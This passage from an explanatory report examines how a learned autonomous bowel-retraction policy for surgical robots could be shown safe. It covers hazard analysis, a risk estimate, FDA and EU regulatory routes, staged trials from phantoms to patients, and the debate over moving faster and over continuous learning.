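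The policy should operate only under conditions that the evidence covers. Mazza and colleagues started the instrument from 20 positions spread over 12 sectors of the camera's view and paired each with one of eight grasp points. This covers the geometry reasonably well, but the phantom had no breathing motion or bleeding. A case for use on patients would also need to set limits on bowel movement, the amount of blood in view, the endoscope models and the wear of the instrument's cables.

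Writing down who decides what can reveal a hazard that is easy to remove. Selecting is one of the four functions in IEC TR 60601-4-1, the technical report behind the levels of autonomy. Here the surgeon selects the spot by pointing to it, but the robot selects when to pull, because its network estimates when the surgeon has hold of the other end. If the robot could pull only while the surgeon pressed a pedal, that choice would return to the surgeon, and a wrong estimate of the phase could no longer start a pull.

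| Hazard | Evidence that would help | Gap today | Check during surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls too hard | Forces on a rig; microscope examination of ex vivo bowel | No force sensor on the Dresden robot yet | Force limit at the instrument |
| Grasps a second loop | Counts on ex vivo and live bowel | Happened in 2 of 15 ex vivo runs | Surgeon confirms the grasp |
| Pulls too early | Tests of the pedal interlock | Start of the pull depends on a network | Pedal |
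| Loses its grip | Repeated grasps of moving bowel | Poor depth perception in live pigs | Sudden drop in force |
| Touches another organ | Filter with a margin measured on a rig | Published filter tests used large, still zones | Distance to marked structures |
| Holds rigidly after an alarm | Rig that reproduces breathing | No published test for this task | Yielding hold |
| Acts on a changed or blocked view | Held-out recordings from patients | No published monitor results for this policy | Runtime monitor |
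| Surgeon takes over late | Rehearsed handovers | No measurements for this task | Log of takeover times |

Demonstrations support the smallest part of the case for use on patients. They can show that the training data cover the stated anatomy and instruments, but not that the policy recovers from a push. Rig tests support claims about disturbances up to a measured size. A safety filter supports a stronger claim, backed by proof, that the tool stays out of a specified region as long as the disturbance never exceeds a bound $D$. The three kinds of evidence can be combined if rig tests measure $D$ and a monitor checks that disturbances in the patient stay within it.

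### Putting numbers on one hazard

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. In practice, engineers often split the likelihood into the probability $P_1$ that a hazardous situation arises and the probability $P_2$ that it then causes harm:

$$P_{\text{harm}} = P_1 \times P_2$$

The robot grasped a second loop in 2 of 15 runs, or 13 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 40 per cent). Suppose the surgeon overlooks one such grasp in 100, and one in 20 of the pulls that follow injures the bowel. Then $P_1 = 0.13 \times 0.01$ and $P_2 = 0.05$, which gives an injury in about 1 in 15,000 retractions, or about 1 in 1,500 operations with ten retractions each. That is within the claim's limit of 1 in 1,000. At the upper end of the interval, the rate is 1 in 500 operations,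 and the claim fails because of this hazard alone.

The surgeon's miss rate matters more than anything the policy does, but there is no data on it. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the surgeon and the robot err independently. Blood or a fold of fat that hides the second loop from the camera also hides it from the surgeon, so the true risk is probably higher than the product. A developer could measure the miss rate before involving patients by showing surgeons recordings of good and bad grasps, mixed in realistic proportions.

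### What the standards require

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to identify foreseeable hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep collecting information after sale. It also ranks the controls, with safe design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. A grasper that physically cannot pinch hard enough to crush bowel is therefore better than a software force limit, and both are better than an instruction to watch closely. The standard leaves the manufacturer to define and defend an acceptable level of risk. It has no specific requirements for training data, although a companion document, BS/AAMI 34971, applies the standard to machine learning.

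IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for surgical robots to IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment. Under IEC 60601-1, the manufacturer specifies the device's essential performance, meaning the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk, and the limits within which they must stay. Tolerance of moving tissue could be one of those functions, but the manufacturer would have to choose how much motion to allow for.

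Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, consider IEC 80601-2-77 a promising step that needs further work. They note that most soft-tissue robots are currently treated as electrical devices rather than true robots, because they cannot be programmed and do not act autonomously. This reasoning does not apply to a robot that runs a learned autonomous policy. IEC TR 60601-4-1 addresses autonomy, but it is a technical report, so its guidance is not binding. Lee and colleagues criticise it for concentrating on technical measures and neglecting how people and robots work together.

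### Routes to the US market

The FDA has three main routes for new devices. Under 510(k), the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, its "predicate". De Novo is for devices of low or moderate risk without a predicate. Premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, is for high-risk devices.

Of the 49 cleared robots in Lee and colleagues' review, 44 came through 510(k) and five through De Novo. Only 19 had clinical data in their documents: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2 and 13 of the 42 at level 1. The level 3 systems mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles, and only one was new in 2015 or later. The distribution across levels does not seem to have shifted much since the review's count ended in 2023. A later review, *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI*, still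 places most cleared surgical robots at level 1. In February, Medtronic (2026) announced the first commercial US operation with its Hugo robot, which is also under the surgeon's control.

A learned retraction policy has no obvious predicate, so the first one seems likely to need De Novo classification or PMA. If the FDA grants a De Novo request, that device can serve as a predicate for later ones. A competitor could then argue that its network is equivalent because it scores as well on the same task. But two networks with the same score can fail under different conditions, as the conflicting rankings of surgical policies show, so a claim of equivalence should include results from the same disturbance tests and show the same failure boundary.

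### Training data and updates

Michelle Tarver, of the FDA's device centre, told a conference that developers must train AI on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate it in those patients, MedTech Dive reported in April 2026. The bowel policy's training data do not reflect patients, since its 120 demonstrations came from a phantom. Recordings of operations on people could help provide realistic images, but not the movements of the assistant's instrument, which nobody records in ordinary keyhole surgery.

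The FDA issued draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices over their lifetime. It put the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority part of its guidance plans for fiscal 2026, and had not yet published it as of April.

The rules on updates are more developed. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer include a plan for future changes to AI software in its original application. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. The plan describes the changes, assesses their benefits and risks, and sets out a protocol for data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lawyers who summarised the guidance, stress that the manufacturer must make the changes exactly as authorised.

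For bowel retraction, a suitable plan might allow retraining for a new endoscope if the new network passes the original rig tests with that endoscope. Teaching the robot to cut would be a different use and would need a new application. The guidance does not specify how much testing is enough for a policy that moves tissue. An earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives six examples, including software for skin lesions, feeding tubes and ventilator settings, but none involves a surgical robot.

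A retrained network is a new controller, so the old network's successes are no longer direct evidence of its failure rate. More data can also make a policy worse in some conditions, as may have happened on pig tissue in the *SurgVIL* experiments. The protocol should therefore repeat the tests that the old network passed, including those with the worst known disturbances, and keep the old version ready so it can be restored quickly.

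### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and to keep gathering clinical evidence after sale. Transitional rules let some older devices stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, but a new robot must comply from the start. The highest class, III, includes therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment, such as closed-loop systems. It is debatable whether this class covers a policy that uses images of the bowel to set how far the robot pulls, and the classification affects how closely an outside body examines the design.

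The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need such an outside review. It comes closest to addressing disturbances, because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system and its surroundings. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Changes that the manufacturer planned and had assessed in advance do not trigger a new assessment, which resembles the FDA's approach. The Act gives no figure for resilience, so a developer still has to decide how much breathing motion the policy must withstand.

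These duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices in December 2026. Under the Act as passed in 2024, they apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to August 2028.

### How safe is safe enough

The best-known figures on harm in robotic surgery are for teleoperated robots. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports in the FDA's MAUDE database from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Injuries and deaths averaged 83.4 reports per 100,000 procedures, or about one in 1,200. In 8.6 per cent of the reports, instruments had operated in ways the surgeon did not intend, so unwanted movement also occurs in robots without learned policies.

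These figures are dated and are not true rates. Many incidents go unreported, some reports are incomplete, and a report does not prove that the robot caused the harm. A trial that recorded every injury would make a new robot look worse than the robots in the database, even if its patients fared equally well. The baseline also depends on the operation. Reports of injuries, deaths and switches to another technique were about twice as frequent per procedure in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology.

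It will also be difficult to tell from the database how learned policies fail. Granados and colleagues cite criticism that MAUDE and its British counterpart, the Yellow Card scheme, record AI-specific failures poorly, and they call for new categories such as model drift, in which performance changes over time. For bowel retraction, a useful report would include the network version, video of the seconds before the event, the forces, and whether the monitor raised an alarm.

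A fairer comparison is between the robot and human assistants in the same kind of operation. If assistants caused a serious injury in 1 of 1,000 operations, a trial would need about 12,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that an equally safe robot's injury rate is less than double theirs. No first trial can be that large. Even matching the one-in-1,200 figure at 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,600 operations without an injury.

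Early trials therefore have to rely on more frequent signs of trouble, such as peak force, repeated grasps and small marks on the bowel. With about 63 patients per group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in peak force of half a standard deviation. Peak force is a useful measure only if laboratory and animal work has shown which forces injure bowel. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* argues that no single metric is enough and recommends a scorecard covering technical performance, movement, safety and clinical validity. Scores in these areas should not be averaged, because smooth movement does not make up for a torn bowel.

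### From the bench to the first patients

Granados and colleagues recommend the IDEAL framework, which takes a surgical innovation through five stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term monitoring. *Humanoid Robots in the Operating Room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, 2026) also proposes introducing robots with embodied AI in stages. The table applies this staged approach to bowel retraction. Its numbers are examples that a trial team would have to justify, not requirements from any standard.

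| Stage | What it tests | Go on after | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom on a motion stage | Breathing, blood, camera shifts and their combinations | 300 runs within the force limit | The policy fails inside its stated conditions |
| Ex vivo pig bowel | Damage from grasping and pulling | 100 undamaged segments from many animals | A tear, or a pull on an unnoticed second loop |
| Live pigs | Breathing, bleeding and injuries that appear days later | 30 animals without a serious injury | Any perforation |
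| Patients, with the policy only watching | Real images, and the frequency of alarms | 50 operations with few false alarms | Dangerous proposed movements without an alarm |
| First supervised patients | Handover and forces on human bowel | 20 patients and an independent review | Any serious injury, or frequent takeovers |
| Comparative trial | Results against human assistants | A sample size fixed in advance | An independent committee finds excess harm |

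Success at one stage of testing does not make the next stage unnecessary. Even if 30 pigs underwent the operation without a serious injury, the true injury rate could still be almost 10 per cent. Researchers should also keep some animals alive for several days after the operation, because crushed bowel may not leak until later.

In the watching stage, a human assistant holds the bowel while the policy receives the same images and the system records the commands it would have sent. This tests whether the monitor works outside the laboratory without adding risk to the patient. It does not test how the policy would recover from its own mistakes, because its commands never move the tool.

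The first patients could be people whose surgeon is about to remove a segment of bowel anyway. If the robot handles only that segment, a bruise would have little lasting effect, and a pathologist could examine the tissue afterwards. A tear could still leak into the abdomen, so the surgeon would have to be ready to seal it.

A rule that pauses the trial after the first serious injury protects patients from a very bad policy better than from a mediocre one. The chance of a pause within 20 patients is 64 per cent if the true injury rate is 5 per cent, but only 18 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Takeovers are more frequent and can give an earlier warning. Suppose the trial also pauses if the surgeon has to take over in six or more of the first 20 patients. A policy that needs a takeover in 10 per cent of patients would trigger this rule about 1 per cent of the time, and one that needs it in 40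 per cent would do so 87 per cent of the time. Surgeons should not receive credit for avoiding takeovers, or they may wait too long to take over.

The team must keep the network fixed during each stage, or the results will come from a mixture of policies. In the US, a trial of this kind would normally need an investigational device exemption, which is the FDA's permission to study a device it has not cleared. The surgeon-controlled Hugo went through such a trial, and it would be hard to justify requiring less of a robot that moves by itself. Granados and colleagues also want patients to be able to accept AI assistance while refusing to let developers reuse their data.

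### The case for moving faster

Caution can also harm patients. Granados and colleagues cite a worldwide shortfall of about 143 million operations a year and a projection that cancer cases needing surgery will rise by 52 per cent between 2018 and 2040. Mazza and colleagues give staff shortages as a reason to automate the assistant's work. Human performance also varies, and surgical teams that communicate poorly have more complications and deaths. Insisting that a robot match the best assistant could leave patients worse off if the alternative is a tired trainee or a cancelled operation.

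This argument is strongest in hospitals that have robots and surgeons but too few assistants. A supervised policy still needs a surgeon to watch it, so it cannot help a hospital without surgeons. Granados and colleagues acknowledge that these technologies remain unaffordable for the health systems that would benefit most. They also cite evidence that people and AI together perform worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially on decision-making tasks. Adding a supervisor therefore does not necessarily make a policy safer, so a trial has to test the policy and its supervisor together.

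Radiosurgery offers some precedent for using autonomous machines on patients. Gumbs and colleagues point out that these machines deliver a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while the clinician supervises. Staff can check that plan before treatment begins, but they can't inspect a learned policy's movements beforehand, because the policy selects each one during the operation based on live observations of the tissue.

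Granados and colleagues want regulators to reconsider which robots count as moderate risk, since greater autonomy may justify the high-risk class. They are especially concerned about "predicate creep", in which a series of 510(k) clearances leads to a very different device without a rigorous review. They cite a study in which most recalls of AI-enabled devices involved recent products with poor clinical validation, many of them cleared through 510(k). Lee and colleagues had described the same problem in 2024, but also warned that premarket approval takes much more time and money, which could keep out small companies and leave specialties with small markets further behind. As a compromise, regulators could require disturbance tests and clinical data for any learned policy that moves tissue, whichever regulatory route it takes.

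Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, writes that AI-trained robots have performed gallbladder removals without direct human intervention. The published SRT-H trial covered one part of that operation, on pig organs outside the body. A hospital that treated such a result as evidence about patients would skip most of the stages in the table.

Some of the proposed reforms could weaken the evidence. Granados and colleagues expect simulated trials to expand, and they expect retrospective studies with virtual control patients to replace some randomised trials. A simulated trial contains only the disturbances its designers put in. Virtual controls require records of similar operations, and no such records exist yet for a learned policy that holds a patient's bowel.

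Continuous learning is the hardest proposal to reconcile with an assurance case. Granados and colleagues envisage robots that adapt to individual surgeons and anatomies during clinical use. They recommend standard protocols for updates, audit trails and spot checks by regulators. In *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery—if regulatory questions addressed*, the announcement of their article, Granados calls AI's ability to learn "an unprecedented puzzle". Spot checks would find a slow decline in performance, but an update made after one operation could introduce a fault that injures the next patient before any check. A robot could collect data from every operation without that risk if its developers retrained the network elsewhere and repeated the rig tests before releasing the update.
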